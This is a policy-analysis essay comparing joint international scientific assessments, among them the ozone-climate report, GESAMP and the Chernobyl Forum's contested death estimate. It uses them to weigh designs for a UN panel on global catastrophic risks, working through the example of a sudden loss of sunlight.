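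Both treaties also had bodies that could receive the report. In May the climate convention's scientific body drafted a text thanking the two panels (UNFCCC's *Special report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2005)). It also asked to be told within a year whether the Protocol's parties had considered the report, and the ozone treaty's staff replied in UNFCCC's *Submission from the Ozone Secretariat*.

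Governments did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016, 11 years after the report. The report probably made the later talks easier, because it gave climate and ozone negotiators a common account of the chemicals and their substitutes. But nobody can separate its influence from that of other research and diplomacy in those years.

### Biodiversity and climate

The IPCC and IPBES, the biodiversity panel, chose a much lighter arrangement. They assembled a committee of 12 scientists, which selected 50 experts for a four-day online workshop in December 2020. The report came out about six months later, on 10 June 2021. IPBES (2021) calls this the first collaboration between the two panels, although they had coexisted since 2012.

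IPBES and the IPCC had a strong case for working together. Governments and researchers tend to treat climate change and the loss of species as separate problems, but a solution to one can make the other worse. For instance, a government might destroy a species-rich grassland by planting fast-growing trees to store carbon. Pörtner, Scholes and colleagues (2021) examined such conflicts, and measures that would help with both problems, in *IPBES-IPCC co-sponsored workshop report on biodiversity and climate change*.

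Governments apparently never voted on the report, which helps to explain why it took months instead of years. It also means that no government committed itself to the findings. The report led to no obvious government decisions, though the workshop may have been meant mainly to get researchers talking.

### Half a century of advice on the sea

GESAMP, the UN agencies' joint group of experts on protecting the marine environment, is the closest thing to a permanent federation. According to UNESCO's oceanographic commission, the IOC, several agencies were worried about marine pollution by the late 1960s and risked duplicating one another's work. In 1969 they set up a single group of scientists to advise them all. The original sponsors were the IOC and the UN agencies for food, shipping and weather, and six more organizations have joined since, according to the UK's National Oceanography Centre.

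In 1993 the sponsors widened the group's remit from pollution to all the ways people damage the marine environment. They could apparently do this by agreement among themselves, without negotiating a new treaty. *GESAMP*, from the UN shipping agency IMO, gives the need for science that crosses sectors as a reason for having a joint body.

In its first 35 years or so, the group produced 43 detailed studies and four broad assessments of the state of the seas, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection*. Its longest-running working group has the narrower job of rating the hazards of chemicals that ships carry. These ratings are for use under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. They are probably the group's most dependable source of influence, because cargo regulators need to know how dangerous each chemical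 is.

The broad assessments had a less certain audience. According to the FAO, the UN food agency, the UN's Commission on Sustainable Development was concerned that the group had no established way to deal with scientists representing governments. Eight UN bodies sponsored the group by 2002, according to *Caring for the sea* (Duce and Huber, 2002), a review of its history. But two years earlier, those sponsors had commissioned an independent review to examine, among other things, whether the group was still needed.

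The reviewers said yes, but recommended sweeping changes to how the group worked, what it published and how its advice reached people. After decades of work and with many sponsors, the group evidently still didn't know who its readers were. The sponsors then planned a "New GESAMP", whose regular jobs would include identifying new threats to the sea and advising on how the agencies could better coordinate their monitoring (FAO).

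### The Chernobyl Forum

The Chernobyl Forum had the hardest task, because its members had spent years competing with one another. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) describes the confusion after the Soviet Union broke up, when the United States and the WHO each claimed to have exclusive agreements with the affected countries. The European Commission strongly discouraged joint studies with the WHO for five years. In 1990 doctors had told a team organized by the IAEA about thyroid cancers in children, but the team largely discounted the reports, which turned out to be right.

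In early 2003 the IAEA brought eight UN organizations and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine into one process. IAEA's *Chernobyl* (2008) sets out how it worked:

1. The IAEA coordinated a group of experts on the environment, and the WHO coordinated another on health. Between them the experts came from 12 countries. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) dealt with the economic effects.
2. The two groups reviewed the evidence for about two years and gave their reports to the Forum in early 2005.
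3. At a single meeting in April 2005, the Forum approved both reports as the common position of all 11 members.
4. In September, press officers from the IAEA, the WHO and UNDP publicized the results, and 250 people attended a conference about them in Vienna.

Getting 11 members to approve one account of such a contentious disaster was an achievement, and the conclusions were useful. The Forum found that the accident had caused thousands of thyroid cancers, but that poverty and mental illness had become larger threats to the affected communities than radiation.

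Critics objected to who was in charge. A 2002 UN strategy had called for a research board where scientists with dissenting views could argue their case. Baverstock and Williams complain that the Forum replaced this board without that wider membership, and that the IAEA, which started the Forum, has a mandate to promote nuclear technology. The two had helped to report the childhood thyroid cancers in 1992 and met disbelief, which gave them a personal reason to distrust the agencies and a good example of the agencies being wrong.

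### Where the figure of 4,000 came from

WHO's *Chernobyl*, the news release that launched the Forum's findings, promised "definitive answers" and said that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation. The Forum's own digest, *Chernobyl's Legacy*, is much more careful. It says the number of fatal cancers cannot be estimated reliably, and it applies the figure of 4,000 only to the roughly 600,000 people who received the highest doses, about 100,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway.

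Another five million people lived in less contaminated areas. For them the digest gives no number of deaths, only a "more speculative" increase in cancer mortality of less than 1 per cent. If cancer normally kills the same share of these people as of the first group, it would kill about 830,000 of them. An increase of less than 1 per cent could therefore mean up to roughly 8,000 additional deaths, twice the headline figure.

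A rough calculation from the Forum's doses leads to the same conclusion:

| Group | People | Average dose | Collective dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 mSv | 20,000 person-sieverts |
| Evacuees | 116,000 | 33 mSv | 3,800 person-sieverts |
| Residents of the most contaminated areas | 270,000 | 50 mSv | 13,500 person-sieverts |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 5,000,000 | 10–20 mSv | 50,000–100,000 person-sieverts |

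The news release put the expected deaths among the clean-up workers at 2,200, which implies a risk of about 11 per cent per sievert. This is close to UNSCEAR's estimate for a sudden dose, before any halving to allow for slow exposure. At 11 per cent, there would be about 4,100 deaths in the first three groups, almost exactly the headline figure, and 5,500 to 11,000 in the last group. At the 5 per cent that radiation agencies normally use, the totals would be about 1,900 and 2,500 to 5,000 respectively. Either way, the last group, which the headline figure left out, accounts for more than half of the deaths.

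In April 2006 the WHO itself published a larger estimate of up to 9,000 deaths, which included the less contaminated areas (UN News, *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*). Estimates for larger populations were higher still. Baverstock and Williams cite one of 16,000 deaths across Europe, with a range of 7,000 to 38,000. Two independent scientists, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide in a report that a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned (Greens/EFA (2006)). Greenpeace predicted 93,000, according to the Health Physics Society. But an official at a Russian nuclear safety institute thought even 4,000 was exaggerated, and expected about 100 deaths in Russia and similar numbers in Belarus and Ukraine (RFE/RL).

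Many of these estimates are compatible because they count different people. Most are also inferences that nobody could check by observation, and UNSCEAR, a member of the Forum, later advised against multiplying very small doses by large populations. It was reasonable to leave the five million out of the main estimate, but it was a mistake to publish the remaining number as the accident's total death toll.

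### Who was responsible for the number?

The release called the figure new and attributed it to a team of more than 100 scientists. According to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation*, the figure came from a 1996 paper by seven scientists. The lead author, Elisabeth Cardis, said her paper "was never meant to make the headlines of the newspapers 10 years later". The joint process gave a fairly old estimate the authority of eight UN organizations but did little to improve it.

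The agencies later explained the release in different ways. *Chernobyl's death toll*, an opinion piece by the environmental journalist Rob Edwards, reports that a WHO radiation scientist called it a "political communication tool" that might not be the best approach scientifically. An IAEA spokeswoman defended it as a bold attempt to counter much higher claims. Edwards is openly hostile to the IAEA and the quotations are second-hand, so they deserve some caution. Still, they suggest that nobody felt fully responsible for the sentence most people read.

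The Forum approved the experts' reports in April. The press release came five months later, and there is no sign that the experts or all 11 members checked it as carefully. The IAEA's head made the same error in a speech at the Vienna conference, giving 4,000 as the total number of deaths.

Agreement among the governments did not last long either. In April 2006, a year after approving the Forum's common position, Belarus hosted a conference that reported a 23 per cent higher risk of cancer among clean-up workers and a 25 per cent higher risk of breast cancer among women in contaminated areas. Belarus circulated the results at the UN (Dapkiunas (2006), in *Letter dated 27 April 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Belarus*). The Forum had found no clearly demonstrated increase in cancers other than those of the thyroid. The conference admitted that research had not yet linked the extra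 cancers directly to radiation, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, but their emphasis was very different.

### What the Forum changed

The UN Secretary-General delayed a report to the General Assembly so that he could include the Forum's findings. He suggested that governments might need to concentrate medical monitoring on people at high risk and spend more on ordinary health care (United Nations' *Optimizing the international effort to study, mitigate and minimize the consequences* (2005)).

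This advice fitted a decision the UN had made in 2002, a year before the Forum existed, to move from emergency aid to long-term development in the affected areas. The findings gave that policy scientific support but can't have caused it.

The three governments also asked the Forum for recommendations, which its members agreed on by consensus. The Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's legacy* describes these as mostly generic advice. One would expect little more from a text that had to suit three governments and eight organizations, ranging from a nuclear agency to a development bank.

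### Why some joint work goes better

Having a user ready for the assessment seems to matter most. GESAMP is a particularly good example because the same sponsors supported both its ratings of ship cargoes and its broad assessments, yet the ratings had a much clearer use. Two treaty bodies were waiting for the ozone and climate report. The biodiversity workshop had a good question and expert authors, but no one had to respond to it.

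A shared question also keeps a joint assessment specific. The parties to both treaties wanted to know what HFCs did and what could replace them, so the assessment could cover both points without anyone first deciding which treaty mattered more.

A joint report is less likely to become two separate reports if its parts share authors and editors. Coordinators from both panels worked on the whole text of the ozone and climate report. The Chernobyl Forum divided health and environment between two agencies, which was efficient but led critics to ask whether the WHO had deferred to the IAEA.

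Each additional approval makes delay more likely. If each body in a federation independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a text on time, the chance that all of them would do so would be 73 per cent for three bodies and 53 per cent for six. Any change one body demanded might also have to go back to the others. A single meeting, like the Forum's in April 2005, avoids much of this, but even one approval can be slow, as the IPCC's dispute over its timetable shows.

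A single meeting also does not prevent weak wording. The Forum's members could all accept a number for the people with the highest doses, where the evidence was best, and a vague percentage for everyone else. Bodies writing about an extreme outcome would likewise be tempted to quantify the part they agreed on and mention the rest only briefly, and readers would then mistake the agreed part for the whole risk.

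These cases probably make joint work look easier than it is, because they all produced a text, and attempts that collapse early leave little behind. The research board that the UN planned for Chernobyl, for example, never got started.

### Secrets and adversaries

None of these bodies had to write about an active weapons programme or agree on a text with a government that was hiding one. HFCs, endangered species and ship cargoes can cause bitter disputes, but a country doesn't lose a military advantage by letting scientists study them.

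Soviet authorities hid the details of the Chernobyl accident until the radioactive cloud reached sensors at a Swedish nuclear plant (Gale 2026, *Chernobyl at 40 years*). People in the affected areas lacked reliable information for years. But by the time the Chernobyl Forum met, the Soviet Union had been gone for more than a decade, and its successors wanted international help and no longer had a reason to hide the accident.

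Governments can be slow to release information about weapons even when they are open about accidents. Baverstock and Williams give the example of the US National Cancer Institute. By 1992 it had finished recalculating how much radioactive iodine Americans had absorbed from nuclear tests in Nevada, and found that earlier estimates were much too low. It published the results only after a newspaper leak in 1997. Details of current weapons would be far harder to obtain, since these tests had ended long before and the information concerned the health of the government's own citizens.

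Separate bodies could still write a joint assessment of the consequences of nuclear war. Much of the science on smoke, harvests and radiation is public, and the authors could use invented scenarios instead of real war plans. They would struggle to agree on which scenarios were realistic, because governments keep their targets secret. Government approval would also be more dangerous than it was for Chernobyl. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were dealing with the aftermath of an accident, whereas nuclear-armed states would be approving an account of what their own weapons might do. Three of those states voted against setting up the current UN study.

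Chemical and biological weapons pose a different problem, because the most useful details could help an attacker. The OPCW's scientists might be unable to share what inspectors learn in confidence, and the biological weapons treaty doesn't yet have a scientific body that could join the work. A joint report could leave out recipes and confidential data and still estimate how many hospital beds or doses of medicine an attack would require. Any estimate of how likely an attack was would be much less reliable, since it depends on intentions and abilities that would-be attackers try to conceal.

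## What a cross-hazard panel could take from these bodies

Most of the existing bodies have a feature worth borrowing for a cross-hazard panel, but none would make a good template. Each feature depends on conditions that hold for only some hazards.

| Feature | Where it comes from | What it depends on | Hazards for which that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists control the final text | Ozone panels, UNSCEAR | Governments and regulators trust the authors | Radiation, ozone loss, asteroids, eruptions; doubtful for weapons |
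| Scenarios without a probability | UN panel on nuclear war | Scientists can model what follows a given event | Nuclear war, eruptions, asteroids; partly pandemics |
| A duty to reply to advice in writing | OPCW science board | Someone runs an organization that can act on it | Chemical weapons; pandemics, through the WHO |
| Decisions on a fixed schedule | Montreal Protocol | Governments already share rules or a fund | Ozone loss, climate change; possibly pandemics |
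| Thresholds agreed in advance | Asteroid bodies | Scientists can measure the danger early, and the first step is cheap | Asteroids; partly eruptions and outbreaks |
| Repeated checks on preparedness | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | Steady money, and something to count | All, for supplies and delivery times |
| One question for one team of authors | The 2005 report on ozone and climate | Someone is waiting for the answer, and the evidence is public | Loss of sunlight, natural pandemics; not active weapons programmes |
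| Regular exercises | Asteroid bodies, OPCW | People with authority take part | All |

Scenarios should be the easiest feature to borrow, because they require only a model of what an event would do. Thresholds are harder to borrow, because a panel covering every hazard would need a separate threshold for each one and an organization ready to act on it, and most hazards have neither.

A duty to reply and a fixed schedule work only if the reader can act on the report. A cross-hazard panel that reported to the General Assembly would have 193 member states as readers, none of them required to act, so it would need to identify a specific user for each report.

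Disaster exercises probably deserve more attention than they get. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace the two asteroid bodies partly to exercises in which NASA, the US emergency agency FEMA and international specialists rehearsed the response to an impact. Participants realized that countries needed to coordinate better, and a UN committee then made the recommendations that led to both bodies. A similar exercise about a year of failed harvests would be a cheap way to find out which organizations a panel would need.

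### How likely is a sudden loss of sunlight?

A good test of either a federation or a standalone panel is whether it could estimate the likelihood and severity of a sudden loss of sunlight that cuts world harvests. A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could each cause such a loss by filling the upper atmosphere with soot, reflective particles or dust.

A full answer requires estimating how often each event happens, how much it would cool the planet, how much food the world would lose and how many people would starve, then combining the results for all three causes.

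Published estimates for the first step vary enormously. Three of the estimates below come from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US government. The estimate for eruptions of magnitude 7 or more comes from Stauffer and colleagues.

| Event | Estimate | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of magnitude 7 or more | 1 in 6 per century | 17 per cent |
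| Supereruption, the largest class | Once in about 15,000 years | 0.7 per cent |
| Impact by an asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | 0.001 per cent |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century disagree | From negligible to over 80 per cent |

On these figures, supereruptions are nearly 700 times as frequent as impacts by three-kilometre asteroids. Asteroid impacts, the cause with the best international warning system, therefore contribute almost nothing to the total. Even the smaller asteroids that could cool the planet hit much less often than supereruptions occur.

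How much eruptions contribute to catastrophic risk depends on which eruptions are counted. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at about 1 in 10,000. According to Sundaram and Mani, Mani and a colleague objected, putting the chance of a civilization-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6.

These numbers partly measure different things, since an eruption can be enormous without ending civilization. A rate of 1 in 6 per century implies eight or nine eruptions of magnitude 7 or more in the past 5,000 years, all of which civilization survived. But the world now relies more on trade, and Mani has also argued that a smaller eruption could do global damage if it happened near major shipping lanes and undersea cables. An assessment body could at least require each side to state which eruptions it was counting.

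### Who could supply each estimate

The next table sets out which bodies cover the first four steps.

| Step | Nuclear war | Large eruption | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nobody | No intergovernmental body | IAWN and the astronomers in it |
| Cooling | UN panel on nuclear war | Nobody, though the ozone panels have relevant experts | Nobody |
| Crop loss | UN panel on nuclear war | Nobody | Nobody |
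| Famine | UN panel on nuclear war | Nobody | Nobody |

Existing bodies cover only 4 of the 12 combinations, and 3 of those 4 depend on a panel from which the General Assembly has requested just one report. No body has the job of combining the causes.

**Likelihood.** No intergovernmental body appears to assess large eruptions. In research dating from 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found that volcanologists coordinate mainly through a non-governmental scientific association. UNESCO's geological hazards programme mentions supereruptions in its overview, but Rhodes and Kemp found no sign of work on them. Nine advisory centres warn airlines about volcanic ash, but these warnings don't help farmers. Volcanologists could supply estimates, though Willis and colleagues point out that the geological record is incomplete and monitoring is inadequate. For nuclear war, the UN panel's mandate doesn't include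 estimating a probability.

**Cooling.** The UN panel will estimate the effect of soot. The ozone treaty's scientific panel is the closest match for eruptions, because it has been assessing proposals to cool the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere, and large eruptions also produce such particles. Stauffer and colleagues think the effects of large eruptions on climate could last a decade or more. No body is an obvious match for dust from an asteroid impact, since the asteroid bodies work on finding and deflecting the object.

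**Crop loss.** Plants respond to cold, darkness and drought whatever the cause, so the UN panel's crop research could partly apply to the other two events. Researchers would still need to rerun their models, because soot, volcanic particles and dust block light in different ways and for different lengths of time.

**Famine.** The World Food Programme and the FAO are the natural sources of data on food stocks and trade, but the number of deaths also depends on how governments behave. Suppose harvests fall by a quarter for three years, so the world loses nine months' worth of food, and stocks replace three months' worth. The remaining shortfall is one-sixth of what people normally eat over those three years. If everyone shared it equally, each person would eat about 17 per cent less. If some people ate normally and the rest got nothing, 1.3 billion of the world's 8 billion people would have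 no food.

Existing estimates of severity use different measures. According to Stauffer and colleagues, a very large eruption could reduce the food intake of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people. The best-known figure for nuclear war, up to 5 billion, counts people who would starve to death. A government can't compare the two disasters until someone expresses both in the same unit, such as the share of the world's calories lost each year.

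### Combining the causes

An invented example shows what the last step could add. Suppose that one in five eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, and half of nuclear wars, would cut world harvests by at least 10 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of nuclear war in the next century is between 1 and 30 per cent.

- Eruptions contribute 17 per cent × 1/5, or about 3 per cent.
- Nuclear war contributes between 0.5 and 15 per cent.
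- Large asteroids contribute about 0.001 per cent.

The total is therefore between about 4 and 18 per cent per century. That range would help a government decide whether to prepare for failed harvests, because even the lower figure is about 1 in 25. Eruptions account for most of that lower figure, so the government could act before experts agree about nuclear war. The range is useless, though, for deciding how much to spend on preventing war.

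This is the best argument for assessing hazards together. The case for food reserves would depend on the disputed probability of war if a report covered only war, and a report on eruptions alone would omit what may be the larger cause of food shortages.

### How each design would handle the question

A federation could start with the UN panel's work on soot and crops and add the astronomers and the ozone panel's experts. It would probably describe the aftermath of a nuclear war well, but it would leave out the likelihood of war and nearly everything about eruptions. Its member bodies might also assume different food stocks or levels of trade, and the federation might lose its main contributor once the UN panel delivers its report.

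A standalone panel could assign authors to every step and make them use the same assumptions. Under Bressler and Alstott's design, the question would suit the working group on subjects common to several hazards. But their definition of catastrophe covers only worldwide collapse or extinction. Authors who applied it strictly could leave out magnitude 7 eruptions, which in the example account for nearly all the risk from natural causes. They would also review only existing research, so they could report other people's estimates but might not be able to run the models needed to combine them.

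Neither a federation nor a standalone panel could easily produce a probability of nuclear war. A federation would have nobody to ask for one. A standalone panel could ask experts, but delegates from nuclear-armed states and their allies might refuse to endorse the answer. Either could avoid the problem by publishing two totals, one that includes nuclear war and one that excludes it.

### Existing attempts to compare hazards

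UNDRR, the UN Secretary-General's office and RAND have each tried to compare many hazards, by quite different methods.

UNDRR's briefing on hazards that could escalate comes closest to the idea of a shared consequence. Stauffer and colleagues describe both volcanic and nuclear winters, and they argue that hazards with common features may need common remedies. Their selection method is much less useful to a government, because it measured agreement that a hazard could escalate without estimating how likely or severe it is. All 26 experts who judged international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while those who judged flash floods split 38 to 39. Hazards with fewer than five responses were excluded, so asteroids could have missed the final list because experts disagreed about them or because too few responded.

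The briefing seems to have led mainly to more discussion, including UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue*, a session on how research should change in response. Stauffer and colleagues thanked the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, where two of them worked, for funding the survey and the literature review. Such funding is a reasonable way to start a project, though it would be fragile as long-term support.

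The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report*, published in 2025 from data collected in 2024, has a much wider audience. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks, and the report's importance score combines the two ratings. Climate change inaction came first with 37.2 points and "space-based events" last with 23.4. Weapons of mass destruction came 16th, though only 1.5 points behind the risk in 10th place.

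These scores measure opinion, and the United Nations (2024) told respondents that they needed no specialized knowledge of any risk. When asked when each risk would seriously harm a substantial part of humanity, 35 per cent chose 2040 to 2050 for space-based events. That is far too pessimistic if they meant large asteroids, but they may have meant solar storms or failing satellites. Opinions can also change faster than the physical danger from eruptions or asteroids. Large-scale war ranked 10th in this survey, but according to the magazine Veja, a world war ranked first in new results that the UN published in September 2026.

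The survey can't be used to answer the question about sunlight, because its categories split the causes among natural hazards, weapons and space, and there is no category for global harvest failure. But it did influence a decision. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* lists what the Secretary-General promised in response, including an immediate task team on false and misleading information, the risk that stood out most in the survey. His own office had guided the *UN Global Risk Report 2024*, according to the report's website. That probably made a response more likely, and it supports the idea of finding a user before the work begins.

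Others used the survey to promote causes they already supported. The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* presents the results as a warning about pandemics, which respondents ranked 12th. This reading was fair, because the UN had also listed a new pandemic among the important risks for which institutions were least prepared, but supporters of several other causes could make the same argument.

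RAND's assessment is the most useful of the three for comparing hazards. In 2022 the US Congress ordered the government to assess global catastrophic risk, and RAND published its report two years later. Of its 19 authors, 12 worked in small teams on AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The other seven worked on themes common to all six hazards.

Willis and colleagues compare each hazard's worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence. Rating the evidence separately should stop readers from trusting every estimate equally, but the likelihoods remain hard to compare. The report gives supervolcanoes an annual probability, nuclear war a range so wide that it excludes almost nothing, and pandemics no number. The team already worked for one organization on one report, so putting all the assessors on a standalone panel would not make the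 evidence comparable either.

Organizing the comparison by hazard can also keep readers from noticing measures that would help with several hazards. To improve recovery, Willis and colleagues suggest stockpiling food for a nuclear war, developing "replacement resources to sustain populations" for a supervolcano, and making civilization more resilient in case of an asteroid impact. These measures overlap, so the same spending could help with all three.

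### Cost, staff and time

Published budgets suggest that assessment is cheap. The IPCC's budget of roughly $4.5 million a year comes to about $22–32 million over a full cycle. The OPCW's annual budget of about €70 million is more than 15 times the IPCC's, but most of the OPCW's work isn't assessment, and it has to send inspectors around the world. UNSCEAR's shortfalls show that a new panel should worry about whether its money will arrive as well as how much governments promise.

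Official budgets also leave out most of the labour. Suppose 200 volunteer authors each gave a quarter of their time to a panel, and employing a researcher costs $100,000 a year. Their universities and governments would be paying for $5 million of work a year, more than the IPCC's whole budget.

| Body or project | Who does the work | Time for one report |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of unpaid authors | 5–7 years per cycle |
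| UNSCEAR | Volunteer experts and 4 paid staff | Over 6 years for its evaluation of second cancers |
| Bressler and Alstott's panel | Volunteers and 5–10 paid staff per working group | About 2 years |
| Ozone and climate report | Experts from two existing panels | 29 months |
| RAND assessment | 19 authors at one organization | About 2 years |
| OPCW group on AI | 15 experts | About 15 months |
| Biodiversity and climate workshop | 50 experts | About 6 months after the workshop |

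The quickest projects had one limited subject and did not need governments to approve the text. Scope and government approval may each affect the timetable more than the choice between a federation and a standalone panel.

### A small core that commissions the rest

A mixed design would try to use existing expertise without inheriting all the gaps. The General Assembly would create a permanent core of perhaps 10 paid staff and a committee of independent scientists. For the question about sunlight, it might work like this:

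1. The core finds a user, such as the World Food Programme or a group of countries that import much of their food, and agrees on the decision the report should inform.
2. It writes a common specification. Every contributor assumes the same population, food stocks and trade, and reports losses in the same units.
3. It commissions the UN panel on nuclear war to work on soot and crops, the ozone panel's experts to work on volcanic particles, and IAWN's astronomers to estimate impacts. It pays for the extra staff they need.
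4. It recruits authors for whatever is left, including the frequency of eruptions, the chance of war and the number of deaths from famine.
5. It combines the results. Each contributing body checks its own part and can publish a disagreement, but none can block the report. One named editor is responsible for the summary and the press release, so that nobody can repeat the Chernobyl Forum's mistake.
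6. It updates the estimates on a fixed schedule, or sooner if one part changes substantially.

The RAND team was already organized a little like this, with specialists on each hazard and a central group. *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026), from the private Global Challenges Foundation, had a looser structure, with one editor and outside experts such as the two co-chairs of the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who study the stability of the planet. The foundation warns that the contributors' organizations do not necessarily endorse what they wrote. A report is much easier to finish without those endorsements, but governments that trust the organizations then have less reason to trust the report.

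Under the mixed design, commissioned bodies could refuse work or deliver it late. The core could pay for their staff but couldn't change their mandates. If the UN panel on nuclear war closes after its report, the core would have to recruit some of the panel's members individually.

The most serious objection is that the core would have to answer the hardest questions with the least authority. Existing bodies already cover what governments were willing to have assessed. They leave out other subjects, including the chance of nuclear war, which governments may have avoided on purpose. Even if the ozone panel's experts took on volcanic cooling, the core would have to fill 7 of the 12 gaps and boxes in the earlier table. It would then effectively be a standalone panel, but without the elected leadership and government endorsement that might make its findings acceptable.

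If the panel stated its conclusions separately, governments that rejected its estimate for nuclear war could still use its estimates for eruptions and its description of what any loss of sunlight would do to food supplies. This works for harvests because the risk from volcanoes alone may justify preparing. It would work much less well for engineered pandemics or AI, where almost everything depends on the disputed probabilities and no natural cause sets a minimum level of risk.
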